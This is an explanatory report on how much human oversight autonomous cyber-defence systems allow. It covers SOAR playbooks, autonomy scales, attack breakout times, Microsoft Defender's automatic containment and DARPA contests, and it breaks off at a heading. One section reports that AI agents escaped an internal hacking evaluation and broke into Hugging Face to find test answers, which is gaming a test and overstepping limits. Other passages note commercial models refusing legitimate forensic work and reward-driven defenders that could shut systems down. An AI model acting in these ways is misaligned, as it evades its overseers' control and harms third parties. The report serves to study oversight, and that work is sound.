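# Human Oversight of Real-Time Autonomous Cyber Defence

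## What is autonomous cyber defence, and where can a person supervise it?

Autonomous cyber defence is software that chooses and carries out defensive actions on a computer network without a person approving each one. It may cut an infected laptop off from the network, block traffic from a hostile address or disable a user's account. Organisations want it because many attackers have automated their work, and because the staff who watch for attacks get more warnings than they can read. However, a wrong action can take effect before anyone has looked at it.

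Those staff work in a security operations centre (SOC), the in-house or hired team that watches an organisation's systems for attacks and responds to them. *A Unified Framework for Human-AI Collaboration in Security Operations Centers* (Mohsin, Janicke and colleagues, 2025) cites a global study in which SOC teams faced 4,484 alerts a day and ignored 67% of them. Human supervision of network defence was therefore already incomplete before software was allowed to act on its own.

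### From a log entry to a response

Suppose that at two in the morning an accounts clerk's laptop starts an administrator's tool that it has never run before. The tool is a legitimate part of the operating system, so a virus scanner does not flag it. The laptop logs the event. The steps that follow are fairly standard, and the Australian Signals Directorate's *Implementing SIEM and SOAR platforms* (2025) describes them on behalf of Australia's cyber-security agency and its foreign partners.

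A security information and event management (SIEM) platform collects the laptop's log together with those of servers, firewalls and cloud services. It compares the event with a baseline of normal activity on that network and with rules the security team has written. Most products also check it against outside intelligence about current attacks. Some then score the result by severity. If the event looks unusual enough, the platform generates an alert.

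Mohsin and colleagues describe a division of labour in which first-tier analysts sort alerts and pass the worrying ones to second-tier analysts, who investigate and carry out containment, which is action that stops an intrusion spreading. An analyst may call the IT department and learn that it was testing an update overnight. The alert was then a false positive, meaning that the system treated harmless activity as an attack. If nobody can explain the event, the team has to respond.

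A SOAR (security orchestration, automation and response) platform can respond to incidents by running playbooks, which are prepared sequences of steps that start when set conditions are met. The Australian Signals Directorate says these steps can include quarantining a system, blocking network traffic and revoking credentials. It also warns that a badly configured platform may misclassify ordinary behaviour as an incident and isolate the machine.

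An analyst who reviews alerts supervises only the last stage of the process, after other people have chosen which logs to collect and built the baseline. If an organisation collects logs from ten of its twelve directory servers, in the agency's example, the platform has a blind spot over the other two, and the analyst cannot make up for the missing logs. The baseline takes at least several weeks to build, and the activity of an intruder who was in the network during that time may have become part of what counts as normal.

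### The range of responses

The mildest response is an alert, which changes nothing on the network and requires only someone's attention. Throttling slows a connection or limits login attempts, so a legitimate user notices a delay. Isolating a machine is more disruptive because its user cannot work until someone reconnects it, and if the machine is a server, neither can anyone who depends on it. Revoking an account affects the person on every device and can shut them out of email, files and cloud services together. The broadest response is a policy change across the organisation, such as blocking a file or an address on every machine, where a single error can affect everyone at once.

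The order is only rough, because the target matters as much as the action. In one configuration that Mohsin and colleagues describe, the system automatically isolates ordinary machines when it finds malware but waits for an analyst before acting on a critical server or a privileged account. Ko (2020) similarly argues in *Cyber Autonomy* that nobody should abruptly shut down the software that runs a nuclear power plant, however good the security reason.

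Whether the organisation can reverse the action also matters. Lohn, Knack and colleagues (2023), in *Autonomous Cyber Defence*, give two examples of risky steps: temporarily stopping a service and permanently wiping a user's computer. Rollback, which means undoing an automatic action and restoring the earlier state, can bring back a stopped service, but it can recover a wiped disk only if someone kept a copy. They add that human defenders, too, rarely have full authority to act without further approval.

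### Playbooks and agents

Ko describes playbooks as hard-coded rules that tie a response to a trigger or a combination of triggers. A person can read a playbook in advance, see everything it will do and object to any step, but cannot foresee every occasion on which the trigger will fire.

Agentic defence leaves more decisions to the software. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) describes agentic AI as systems that work towards loosely defined objectives, adapt to results and sometimes create their own subtasks, while people set the goals, constraints and permissions. Most current designs build on a large language model, the kind of AI that interprets and produces text. *AgentSOC* (2026) describes a proof of concept that ranks several containment steps by their likely effect on the business and by the organisation's policies, whereas a playbook would apply one step in every case. The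 software then sends the high-risk steps to a person.

Some designs fall in between. In *PocketAgents* (2026), language-model agents investigate and file structured reports that may request an action, and a fixed set of rules determines whether the action can go ahead. The investigation is open-ended, but a person can read the rules in advance, much as they would read a playbook.

Mayoral-Vilches (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, argues that security vendors blur the distinction between automation and autonomy. The argument draws on robotics, where automation means executing predefined tasks and autonomy means adapting to situations the designers never programmed. A buyer who mistakes an automated tool for an autonomous one may stop supervising it just when an unfamiliar attack makes supervision necessary. The main example is XBOW, a tool for finding security flaws. Its maker advertised it as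 needing no human input, although company staff reviewed its findings before submitting them. Mayoral-Vilches works for a firm that develops its own security agent, and so has an interest in how other vendors describe their products, but XBOW's maker itself acknowledged the human review.

On that strict definition, a playbook is not autonomous. For supervision, though, whether a system adapts is a separate question from whether it needs approval. A playbook can isolate a server at night without anyone's consent, while a sophisticated agent can be set to wait for a person's approval. Either one counts as autonomous cyber defence when it acts without approval. A person can check a playbook's steps beforehand, but with an agent they can mostly check only the limits on what it may do.

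### Five levels and three roles

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) offers a five-level scale for the approval question. The levels apply to individual actions, so one SOC will normally operate at several of them on the same day.

| Level | Who does what | Example |
|---|---|---|
| L0, manual | A person acts; software may supply information | An analyst reads raw logs and blocks an address by hand |
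| L1, advisory | Software proposes; a person decides and acts | Interpreting odd behaviour in an industrial control system when an attacker may have distorted the baseline |
| L2, approved autonomy (in the loop) | Software prepares an action and runs it once a person approves that action | Isolating a production system that has no automatic rollback |
| L3, bounded autonomy (on the loop) | Software acts within limits that people fixed beforehand; a person can veto or halt it in real time and later audits a sample | Blocking an address, with a block that expires by itself |
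| L4, full autonomy (out of the loop) | Software acts; people learn of it afterwards, if at all | Removing duplicate alerts and ranking the rest |

The L0 example comes from Mohsin and colleagues, and the others come from Ghanem. The limits at L3 form an action envelope, the set of actions, targets and conditions within which software may act without human approval. Ghanem sorts actions into levels largely by whether the organisation can undo them.

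Ghanem believes most disputes about "human oversight" are really about whether the speaker means L2 or L3. The literature supports this view. Mohsin and colleagues use their own five-level scale, on which software at Level 2 waits for an analyst's explicit approval of critical actions, yet elsewhere in the same paper they class Levels 2 and 3 together as "on the loop". Mayoral-Vilches uses a scale from 0 to 5 on which a Level 4 system still needs human oversight, whereas Ghanem's L4 by definition has none. A customer therefore learns very little from a vendor's claim to have reached "level 4" unless the vendor specifies which scale it is using.

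Ghanem also distinguishes three roles that "the human in the loop" tends to merge. The operator performs or approves individual actions, like the analyst who confirms that the clerk's laptop should come off the network. The supervisor adjusts the envelope, for example to include laptops but not the payroll server, watches the software work within it and can stop it. The accountable owner sets the policy, accepts the remaining risk and answers for the outcome at every level, including L4, where no one else has a role.

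Official advice differs somewhat on whether that last person should come from the team that runs the system. The Australian Signals Directorate wants every platform to have an accountable "System Owner" who authorises changes, and recommends choosing that person from the team that maintains it. Ghanem wants the accountable owner to be independent of the team that builds or operates the models. The two roles may not be quite the same, but an owner from inside the team knows the system better than an outsider would and finds it harder to say no.

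Mohsin and colleagues try to express the balance between people and software as a formula. Autonomy A runs from 0 to 1 and depends on the complexity C of the task, its risk R and the analysts' trust T in the system:

A = 1 − (λ₁C + λ₂R)(1 − T)

The two λ terms are weights, and human involvement is H = 1 − A. For a response of medium complexity (C = 0.5) and high risk (R = 0.8), with both weights at 0.5, a trust value of 0.6 gives an autonomy of 0.74, which is Level 3 on their scale. Raising trust to 0.9 increases autonomy to about 0.94, which is Level 4. This takes the person out of the loop even though the action is just as dangerous. With complete trust, A equals 1 whatever the risk.

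That seems a poor guide to severe actions, since a system can earn trust on a thousand easy cases and then meet a hard one. The second equation is also flawed because it treats human involvement as a single quantity that shrinks as autonomy grows. In Ghanem's scheme, the work moves from the operator to the supervisor and the owner.

### What makes supervision real

A person meaningfully supervises an automatic action when they have the information, competence, time and power to change its outcome. An analyst who receives only the line "suspicious process, isolate host?" lacks information, and one who has never investigated that kind of process lacks competence. An analyst lacks time if the software will act in ten seconds regardless, and lacks power if only the vendor can lift the isolation.

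These four conditions condense a longer list from Ghanem, who says that operators who cannot meet them should not be counted as oversight. To check whether the conditions are met, an organisation can plant faults and measure how many a reviewer catches unaided, compare the typical review time with the time available, look through decision records for missing evidence, and run drills to see how long a halt takes. Ghanem's article is conceptual and reports no new experiment, so these checks are proposals, and each organisation has to choose its own pass mark.

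Of the conditions for human oversight, time is the one that automation reduces most. The useful measure is the override window, the time in which a qualified person can still stop or reverse an action before it does harm. This window varies widely. If the defence system takes a clerk's laptop offline at two in the morning, the clerk will probably not notice until breakfast, so the night shift has hours to reverse the action. The same action against a hospital's records server may leave only minutes.

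### From a 2016 contest to working systems

Cyber defence without people had its first large public trial on 4 August 2016, when DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, held the final of its Cyber Grand Challenge in Las Vegas. Seven of more than 100 teams reached the final. According to DARPA's programme page, *Cyber Grand Challenge*, for nearly twelve hours each team's machine had to find flaws in unfamiliar software and patch them within seconds, on a network with no outside connection. Machines earned points for protecting computers, finding opponents' weaknesses and keeping the software working, so a machine could not win by switching everything off.

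DARPA (2016) confirmed that a system named Mayhem was the top scorer and the first machine invited to the human hacking tournament at the DEF CON conference. Ghanem recounts that it came last there. Mayhem was also not very autonomous by the strict test. Lohn and colleagues note that the contest involved almost no machine learning and that the machines relied on techniques people had mostly prescribed. The contest still had a quick commercial effect, and Ko dates the security industry's turn towards selling automation to 2017.

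Six years after the contest, CSET at Georgetown University and CETaS at the Alan Turing Institute in London reviewed the literature on autonomous cyber defence. They also interviewed 23 experts between November 2022 and January 2023, and concluded that nobody had deployed such a system operationally. They counted only systems that "independently compose and implement safe, proportionate and effective courses of action" without direct human tasking. A playbook does not qualify because a person composed it, so the finding was compatible with a great deal of automatic blocking in ordinary companies.

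Lohn and colleagues found that the state of the art was small in scale. They report that the winning entry in a leading competition considered 36 of 158 possible defensive actions on a simulated network of thirteen computers. They expected progress to come from reinforcement learning, in which software improves by trial and error against a numerical reward. But they warned that an agent whose only goal is to keep malware off every system can succeed by turning every system off.

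The more durable part of the report is its list of six requirements for a trustworthy system. Three directly concern supervision. Auditability means that the system logs its decisions and reasons for later review, even when it works too fast for anyone to follow live. Directability means that operators can redirect or terminate it. Observability means that they receive enough data to know what is going on. The other three are adaptability to new threats, security against theft or tampering, and transferability from the training environment to real networks. All six are properties of software, so an organisation could satisfy every one and still have no competent person on shift with time to monitor the system.

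The finding that nothing was in use is now out of date. *OpenSec* (2026) cites surveys that count more than 50 start-ups building agentic SOC products, and CISA (2026), the US government's cyber-security agency, describes agentic AI as increasingly part of mission-critical environments. Neither source shows how much authority customers give these products, which depends on how each system is configured.

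### Three practices that strain oversight

The clerk's laptop has already passed through all three. Automatic response is the most visible because the software changes something and may lock somebody out. The difficulty here is mostly lack of time. Faster containment gives an operator less chance to prevent a mistake, so more depends on the envelope and on rollback.

Behavioural monitoring begins much earlier. The system continuously records what users and devices do and compares it with what it has learned is normal for them. The platform could identify the clerk's two o'clock event as unusual only because it had been recording that laptop, and in effect the clerk, on the ordinary days before. No single moment calls for anyone's approval, so the L2 model, in which a person confirms each action, is hard to apply. The person being monitored is also usually not the one the system informs.

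When organisations share threat data, the human judgement behind a block may have been made at another organisation. They exchange threat indicators, which are signs of an attack such as a hostile address or a file's fingerprint, and many systems can block any indicator they receive. If another company's analyst wrongly lists an address that the clerk's employer needs for payroll, the employer's system may block it automatically.

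## How fast do attacks move, and how much time does that leave a person?

A person can stop an attack only if the whole response finishes before the attacker does the damage. The system has to detect the intrusion, the alert waits until an analyst is free, the analyst investigates and decides, and then the containment itself takes time. These stages make up a time budget:

detection + queueing + review + execution < time to harm

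Suppose detection takes 1 minute, investigation 10 and containment 5, and an analyst picks up the alert at once. The response then takes 16 minutes. If the attacker needs 29 minutes, the defenders have 13 minutes to spare. If the attacker needs 27 seconds, even an analyst who decided instantly would be too late, because the attacker would finish before the alert appeared.

An analyst may well be busy when an alert arrives. Mohsin and colleagues cite a figure of 4,484 alerts a day, or about three a minute. Spending ten minutes on each would keep 31 analysts busy around the clock. Most alerts need much less time than that, but one can still easily wait 13 minutes in a queue.

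The time available to stop the attacker (the time budget) is separate from the time available to correct the defence system (the override window). Automatically isolating the clerk's laptop would use only seconds of the time budget, and the night shift would still have hours to reverse the isolation if it was a mistake.

### How quickly intruders spread

The 29-minute and 27-second figures are both breakout times. CrowdStrike (2026), a large American security company, defines breakout time as the period between an attacker's first access and the move to another system. It is a useful deadline because isolating one machine may be enough before the attacker moves, but afterwards defenders have to find the other compromised machines. Breakout time differs from the time to harm, though. In one 2025 intrusion, data theft began within four minutes of first access. Other intruders spread early and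 then do nothing visible for weeks.

CrowdStrike puts the average breakout time for financially motivated crime in 2025 at 29 minutes and the fastest at 27 seconds. It calls this a 65% increase in speed over 2024, which implies an average of about 48 minutes that year. The figures come from the firm's own threat hunters and analysts, who track more than 280 named groups, and cover only intrusions that CrowdStrike detected. CrowdStrike also sells automated protection, and its announcement of the figures urges security teams to "operate faster than the adversary". The firm benefits if customers conclude that people are too slow, though that is no reason to think the figures are wrong.

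An average is also a poor guide to how often a person would respond in time. If nine intrusions had a breakout time of 2 minutes and a tenth had one of four and a half hours, the average would be about 29 minutes, but a 16-minute response would be too late for nine of the ten. The same response would be in time for all ten if each took 29 minutes. A security team would need to know what share of intrusions take longer than its own response, but CrowdStrike's announcement gives only the average and the record.

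Review probably takes longer when an intrusion involves no malware. CrowdStrike found none in 82% of its detections, because intruders were using valid credentials and approved applications. An analyst who sees a known virus can act at once, but one who sees unusual activity on an employee's account first has to find out whether the employee is the one using it.

### Fourteen days and twenty-two seconds

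*M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) draws on more than 500,000 hours of investigations in 2025 by Mandiant, Google's incident-response business. The median dwell time, which is how long an intruder is in the network before anyone detects it, was 14 days, up from 11 the year before. For espionage, and for North Korean operatives who obtain remote IT jobs, the median was 122 days.

These figures are compatible with CrowdStrike's, since an intruder can reach a second machine within half an hour and still be undetected two weeks later. But they suggest that the remedy for long intrusions is faster detection. Removing the analyst would save almost no time, because a ten-minute review is only about 0.05% of fourteen days. Nearly all of that time passes before anyone detects the intruder, and in 48% of Mandiant's investigations the victim did not find the first evidence itself. Mandiant's sample probably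 leans towards long intrusions, because an organisation that contains an attack in ten minutes has little reason to hire investigators.

Some criminal groups specialise in breaking in and then pass their access to another group, which may deploy ransomware. Mandiant also reports that the median time before this hand-off fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. According to Kutscher, the first group now often installs the second group's tools during the initial infection, so there is little left to hand over.

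The 22 seconds ends when a second group has access, which may be well before that group does anything. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* adds that this kind of handoff appeared in only 9% of the 2025 investigations, up from 4% in 2022. The finding matters mainly for which alerts analysts handle first. A routine malware alert that a busy analyst would leave until later may be the only warning before a much worse intrusion, and Kutscher advises teams to treat such alerts as high priority.

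### Attacks run by AI

Mandiant does not consider 2025 a year in which breaches resulted directly from AI. In July 2026, however, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes an intrusion that an autonomous system ran from start to finish. The agents were OpenAI's and, according to its technical report, had escaped from an internal test of hacking ability and were looking for material to help them solve it.

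The agents in the Hugging Face intrusion were more persistent than fast. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026) counts about 17,600 actions in four and a half days, which is fewer than three a minute. On the busiest day the rate was just over five a minute. Forlini's *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (2026) reports that most of the actions failed, but the agents kept trying.

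The decisive steps came on the evening of Saturday 11 July. The agents had full control of one machine by 19:53 UTC, joined it to Hugging Face's internal network at 21:23, and gained administrator rights across several clusters of servers at 22:43. An analyst who took 16 minutes to respond could have intervened between any two of those steps. Several security tools had produced signals, but the alerts never received a high enough priority, and nobody connected them during the attack. The company has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

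Hugging Face used AI to reconstruct the attack from more than 17,000 recorded events, and says this took hours instead of the usual days. But the commercial models it tried first, which Forlini identifies as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, refused much of the work because their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The team switched to an openly available model on its own servers. A SOC that relies on an outside model for its reviews should allow for delays from such refusals, or have a substitute ready.

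OpenAI had more time to respond but did not use it. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged scanning inside its research environment. Responders traced the activity to a hacking evaluation, and the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. The agents carried on until the service they were misusing failed on 4 July. Faster software might not have helped in June, because people saw the warning and misjudged it. Stopping the June run might not have prevented the later break-in at Hugging Face, which used a different flaw, but OpenAI accepts that some early signals could have led to a faster response. It did not notice suspicious activity from the July intrusion until 19 July, six days after the intrusion had ended.

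The public account comes from the two companies involved, although OpenAI hired outside advisers, including CrowdStrike, to validate its key findings. The agents were trying to get test answers, not money. A criminal with the same access might have started destroying or stealing data on the first evening.

Criminals now use AI agents in attacks. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has seen such attacks increase since September 2026. The attackers combine widely available hacking frameworks with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. The NCSC says these tools work faster than unaided human attackers, search more thoroughly and cost little to run at scale. They are also noisy and therefore easy to detect, though the agency warns that future versions may be stealthier.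 Defenders should need less time to detect each noisy attack, but the growing number of attacks will lengthen the queue of incidents to handle.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested the strongest models against a better-protected target, a simulated company network with no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models compromised the network without human help in every run that finished. According to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes. Its median time was 15.4 hours, at a median cost of $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for the earlier GPT-6 Astra.

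The network had no active defenders, so these times do not show how fast the models would move against a response. The models also had no particular reason to hurry or hide. AISI had switched off their cyber safeguards, and a setup error gave them extra access at the start. The cost may be more useful than the times, because an attacker with a model this capable could afford to try many networks at once, which would add to all their defenders' queues.

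The table applies the 16-minute response to these cases. The clocks start at different points, so the rows are only roughly comparable.

| What the attacker achieved | Time taken | A 16-minute response would be | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest breakout of 2025 | 27 seconds | More than 15 minutes late | CrowdStrike |
| Start of data theft in one intrusion | Under 4 minutes | At least 12 minutes late | CrowdStrike |
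| Average breakout of 2025 | 29 minutes | 13 minutes early | CrowdStrike |
| From control of one Hugging Face machine to several clusters | 2 hours 50 minutes | About 2½ hours early | noze |
| Fastest compromise of AISI's undefended network | 5 hours 18 minutes | About 5 hours early | Constantin |

### Which actions need milliseconds?

In some settings even 27 seconds would be a long time. Yazdinejad, Karimipour and Nathwani (2026), in *Governing Machine-speed Cyber Defence*, describe a "governance latency gap", which arises when safe operation requires faster action than existing regulatory procedures for human judgement, authorisation and accountability allow. Their example is an electricity grid, where a defence system may have to isolate a compromised substation within milliseconds to prevent cascading failures, while the regulatory procedures take minutes or longer. Adding more analysts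 would not close this gap, because nobody can read an alert in a few milliseconds.

In the detailed version of the example, isolating a substation means isolating parts of the data network rather than cutting off the power. The system detects what look like malicious commands to protection relays, the devices that disconnect faulty equipment. Within milliseconds it isolates the affected parts of the network, reroutes control traffic, blocks suspicious outside sources and sets up decoys. Although the scenario is meant to show that people are too slow, the actions with the most direct physical effects still require human authorisation. Under current practice, as Yazdinejad and colleagues describe it, these include changing the relays' logic and operating physical switches.

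The scenario is also deliberately simplified and includes no measurements. Yazdinejad and colleagues say that systems able to choose their own responses without real-time human intervention are still largely conceptual or at an early stage. Their argument shows that such a gap can exist, but not how often a grid operator would face one.

How quickly a defender must act depends mostly on how soon harm would follow otherwise. Blocking a malicious command to a relay may have to happen within milliseconds, because the command could take effect at once. Isolating a laptop has to happen within seconds if the intruder is as fast as the quickest in CrowdStrike's data, but can wait a quarter of an hour if the intruder moves at average speed. Rebuilding servers and replacing credentials across a company, both of which Hugging Face did in its clean-up, can usually wait for a person. Software could therefore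 do the urgent blocking and isolating and leave the rest to an analyst, provided someone has decided beforehand what it may block or isolate.

### Is speed the main problem?

The NCSC says that none of the weaknesses exploited in recent AI-assisted attacks were new, and that good security practice would prevent nearly everything it has seen. If an attack fails at the first step, no analyst has to respond to it. Kutscher similarly traces the vast majority of successful intrusions to basic human and systemic failures. At Hugging Face, the agents obtained administrator rights across several clusters because a shared account was misconfigured. Fixing that error before the attack would probably have helped more than cutting the review time from ten minutes to five.

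This argument has limits. AISI's test network followed many recommended practices, and the NCSC had reviewed its design, yet both models still got through. The NCSC was describing attacks it saw in the autumn of 2026, many of which used cheap open models, and the models in AISI's test were much stronger. After those results, NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) warned that AI progress "changes the risk calculus for all organisations".

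Some writers conclude that defence has to become autonomous as well. Computer Weekly's *Assume autonomy*, an opinion article, argues that the delay while people validate, escalate and decide is now the weakness. However, the speed of attacks is not evidence that defence software will choose the right response, and the same article warns that without a clear view of the network, automation risks becoming guesswork. Martin reports that David Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, expects AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term, because autonomous defence is not yet mature enough to rely on.

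Part of the difficulty is that mistakes do more harm to defenders than to attackers. Most of the attacking agents' actions at Hugging Face failed, but this did the attack little harm. A defence system that got most of its actions wrong would disable the network it was protecting. This may be why NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically* (2026) says that defenders cannot use AI in the same way as attackers.

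Nobody has yet measured the speed of attackers against that of defenders. Siddik (2026), in *Cyber-Capable AI Agents*, reviews the research up to July 2026 and finds no common measure of the two. Siddik thinks the incidents illustrate a need for defensive work at machine speed but do not establish an advantage for either side. Hugging Face's "hours instead of days" is a comparison with the company's usual experience, since no human team analysed the same attack without AI.

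An organisation can measure its own delays by recording when suspicious activity began, when the alert appeared, when an analyst opened it, when the analyst reached a decision and when containment finished. If most of the delay comes before anyone opens the alert, as seems to have happened at Hugging Face, the organisation can improve its alerting and on-call cover before it considers removing the analyst's approval step.

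## What do defence systems already do without asking anyone?

Most organisations stopped requiring approval for the simplest actions long ago. Antivirus software quarantines files it recognises as malicious, and services that protect websites from floods of junk traffic discard it as it arrives. No team could approve every file or packet, and a mistake usually blocks only one file or connection. Isolating a machine or disabling an account is a bigger step, but Microsoft's security suite, Defender, now does both without human approval, through a feature called automatic attack disruption.

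### How Microsoft Defender contains an attack

Suppose the accounts clerk opens a fraudulent email in the afternoon. That evening someone signs in to the clerk's account from an unfamiliar place, and at two in the morning the clerk's laptop starts trying to reach several servers. Each event could have an innocent explanation. Microsoft says that Defender combines signals from email, devices, accounts and cloud applications into a single incident. It then identifies the machines and accounts that the attacker seems to control, in this case the laptop and the clerk's account, and contains them. A simpler blocker would react to one sign at a time, such as a known hostile address.

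Microsoft puts its confidence level for containment actions at 99% or higher. It defines this figure as the precision of its detectors, which is the share of a detector's alarms that turn out to be real attacks. The company tries out a new detector in audit mode, releases it gradually if it meets the standard, and continues to measure it afterwards. The threshold therefore mainly determines which detectors may trigger an action, rather than how certain the software must be about a particular incident.

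Precision does not measure how many attacks the detectors miss. Microsoft also decides for itself which alarms were correct, using machine learning and its own experts. Customers can exempt particular machines and accounts, but Microsoft appears to decide how much certainty is enough. It does so well before any given attack, without knowing what the clerk's employer has to get done that morning.

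Once a detector fires, Defender can take several actions. Two are still in preview, which means Microsoft has released them before they are final.

| Action | What it blocks | How it ends |
|---|---|---|
| Contain device | Communication to and from a suspicious device | An analyst releases the device |
| Isolate device (preview) | Most of a compromised device's traffic, except to security services | A time limit expires, or an analyst releases it sooner |
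| Contain IP address (preview) | Traffic from a malicious address belonging to a device that Defender does not manage | An analyst reverses it |
| Contain user | The account's access to protected devices; the account itself stays enabled | The containment is temporary, and an analyst can end it sooner |
| Disable user | The whole account | An analyst enables it again |

Analysts find out after the software has acted. Microsoft describes a tag and a highlighted notice on the incident, a summary of what the software did, and labels on each suspended account and contained device. Staff who have subscribed to notifications also get an email. On Ghanem's scale, this is L3, or bounded autonomy, if someone is on shift to see the notice and step in. With the same settings, the product is in practice L4 if the SOC is empty until morning.

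Releasing the laptop takes a couple of clicks, but Microsoft advises analysts to finish investigating first, because an attacker could resume as soon as the machine is back. The clerk is therefore locked out until the investigation ends. Microsoft also warns that some organisations run a script that regularly checks that every current employee's account is enabled. Without anyone deciding to, such a script could give the attacker the clerk's account back during the attack.

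A related feature, predictive shielding, anticipates where an attack might go next and applies protective measures to machines the attacker has not yet reached. An analyst reviewing one of these actions has less evidence to judge it by, since the machine may show no sign of intrusion.

### What a customer can switch off

Administrators can exempt user accounts, internet addresses and groups of devices from automated responses, according to Microsoft's *Exclude assets from automated responses in automatic attack disruption*. The company advises against this, saying that exemptions weaken the protection. Microsoft sells the product, but its advice is sensible because an intruder has more time to act on an exempted server.

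According to Microsoft's configuration guide, attack disruption can act without manual approval on device groups with the "semi" automation setting. This includes groups at the level called "require approval for all folders", where Defender investigates alerts automatically but otherwise needs a person's approval for every remediation action. An administrator could reasonably misread that level as meaning that nothing would happen to those machines without consent. To exempt a group from attack disruption, the administrator has to choose "no automated response", which also turns off automatic investigation.

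To turn the whole feature off, a customer has to open a support case with Microsoft and briefly explain the decision. The alerts then continue, but the automatic actions stop. An organisation with the required licences and components may therefore be delegating containment by default, without an accountable owner having chosen to do so.

### How much do organisations delegate?

This makes adoption hard to measure. According to a Microsoft figure reported by Cyber Security News, Defender's device-protection product disrupts about 35,000 incidents each month. Automatic containment is therefore routine, but a count of incidents can't be used to work out how many customers allow the software to isolate machines, how many also let it disable accounts, or how many have exempted their servers. A survey that asked only whether a company "uses automated response" would have much the same weakness,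 because a company that blocks known malware and one that suspends its directors' accounts could both answer yes.

AI agents that investigate alerts or choose responses are a newer form of delegation. IEEE Computer Society's *Cybersecurity in the AI Era* (2026) names Microsoft and CrowdStrike among the organisations that use teams of agents to detect, isolate and patch threats "in hours instead of days". If that description is right, the agents are too slow to stop an intruder who spreads in 27 seconds, and mainly speed up work that used to take analysts days. Faster, narrower automation would still handle the first minutes.

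Other products act on anything unusual, whether or not it looks like an attack. *Self-Healing by design* (Finner, Kumarswamy-Das and Gijsen, 2026) describes one from the British company Darktrace that automatically neutralises abnormal behaviour on company networks. The three writers' employer, the Dutch research organisation TNO, has built software that replaces a misbehaving program with a fresh copy while the wider system keeps running. Replacing a program requires much less certainty than disabling an account, because a restart may well be the right remedy even if the cause is an ordinary fault.

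The TNO software works where programs run in containers, self-contained packages that a computer can discard and start again within moments. A laptop with unsaved work on it is harder to replace. Finner and colleagues say most knowledge about autonomous defence is still "conceptual and abstract". They know of no openly available system that takes into account the organisation's priorities, the outside threat level and the current state of what it is protecting.

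### Defenders trained in simulated networks

Researchers have tried to train more adaptable defenders with reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error method that Lohn, Knack and colleagues expected to drive progress. The best-known tests are the CAGE challenges, a series of public contests that began in 2021. In the early rounds, a defending agent protected a small simulated company network against scripted attackers. At each turn it could inspect a machine, remove malware, set up a decoy or restore a machine from a clean copy. It lost points while the attacker controlled machines and each time it restored one, because restoring interrupts the machine's users.

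Agents can learn to play this game well, though the networks are small, like the thirteen-computer one that Lohn and colleagues described. The simulator also gives the agent a correct score after every move, which no real network can do. It can do this because it tracks exactly which machines the attacker holds, and because its designers have set a fixed penalty for each interruption. During an attack on a real company, nobody knows exactly which machines the attacker holds, and how much disruption restoring the payroll server causes depends on whether it is payday.

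A high score is therefore weak evidence of how an agent would perform on a company's network, and the assessment by Finner and colleagues suggests that the field has not yet solved transfer to real networks. Widely used products such as Defender instead rely on detectors that their makers tested on real customer data, and they are limited to a short list of permitted actions.

### A contest that barred human help

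The largest public test of autonomous systems built on language models gave them a different job, finding and repairing software flaws. This was DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, the successor to its 2016 contest. In the August 2025 final, systems from seven teams worked for about 143 hours on real open-source programs in which the organisers had planted flaws. Each team had $85,000 of cloud computing and $50,000 of credit for language models. *PatchIsland* (2026) explains that teams could not interact with their systems after deploying them.

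Together, the systems found 54 of the 63 planted flaws and patched 43, according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). The 43 patches cover 68% of the planted flaws, or 80% of those found. (Ghanem and one sentence of DARPA's announcement give 68% as the share of found flaws, which does not fit the counts.) At the semifinal a year earlier, the systems had found 37% and patched 25%. In the final, they took 45 minutes on average to submit a patch and cost about $152 per task. They also found real flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA counted 18, and a later study raised the number to 25.

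Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, examined the code and records of all seven systems and found that reliability explained most of the gap in scores. One system stopped working after its central scheduling machine ran out of memory. Two others stopped being competitive, probably because one large project needed about a terabyte of disk space. An on-call engineer might have fixed such problems fairly quickly, but the rules did not allow one.

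Even the winning system failed on every task from one Java project, where it kept sending the regular signal that showed it was running but did nothing else. A company whose defence software failed this way would have no protection, even though the software appeared to be working. Supervising an autonomous system therefore includes checking that it is still doing its job, which takes much less expertise than judging whether its actions are right.

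### Why a patch is easier to check than a containment

The systems in the contest tested their own patches before submitting them. They rebuilt the program with the patch, then reran the input that had triggered the flaw to see whether it still did. All but one also ran the project's own tests to check that the program still worked. If a patch failed, the system could discard it and try again without affecting the program's users.

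Some patches that passed these tests were still wrong. Zhang and colleagues gave two simpler AI agents the same flaws to repair, with evidence of how to trigger them, and had experts review every patch that passed the automatic checks. The experts rejected 38% of one agent's patches and 46% of the other's. The contest's two highest-scoring systems did better, but about 16% and 21% of their patches were still wrong. One bad patch stopped a crash but made a program show the wrong colours at the edges of images. Others limited how many times an endless loop could repeat, without fixing its cause. All these agents used models from 2025 or earlier, and current ones would probably make fewer such mistakes.

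A containment action is much harder to check, because it takes place on the only copy of the network. Nobody can replay the attacker's next move to see whether isolating the laptop would have stopped it. If the software isolates the laptop and nothing bad follows, it may have prevented serious harm, or there may have been no attack. The two cases can look the same for hours, until someone investigates. The harm to the business is also hard to test for in advance, because it depends on facts that may not be in any log, such as the clerk's nine o'clock deadline for sending the payroll file.

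Patches lose much of this advantage when someone has to install them on a live system. A patch that worked on a test copy can still clash with other software or interrupt a service at a bad time. The contest is good evidence that AI can write patches quickly and cheaply, but it did not test whether AI should decide when to install them.

### The NCSC's case against symmetry

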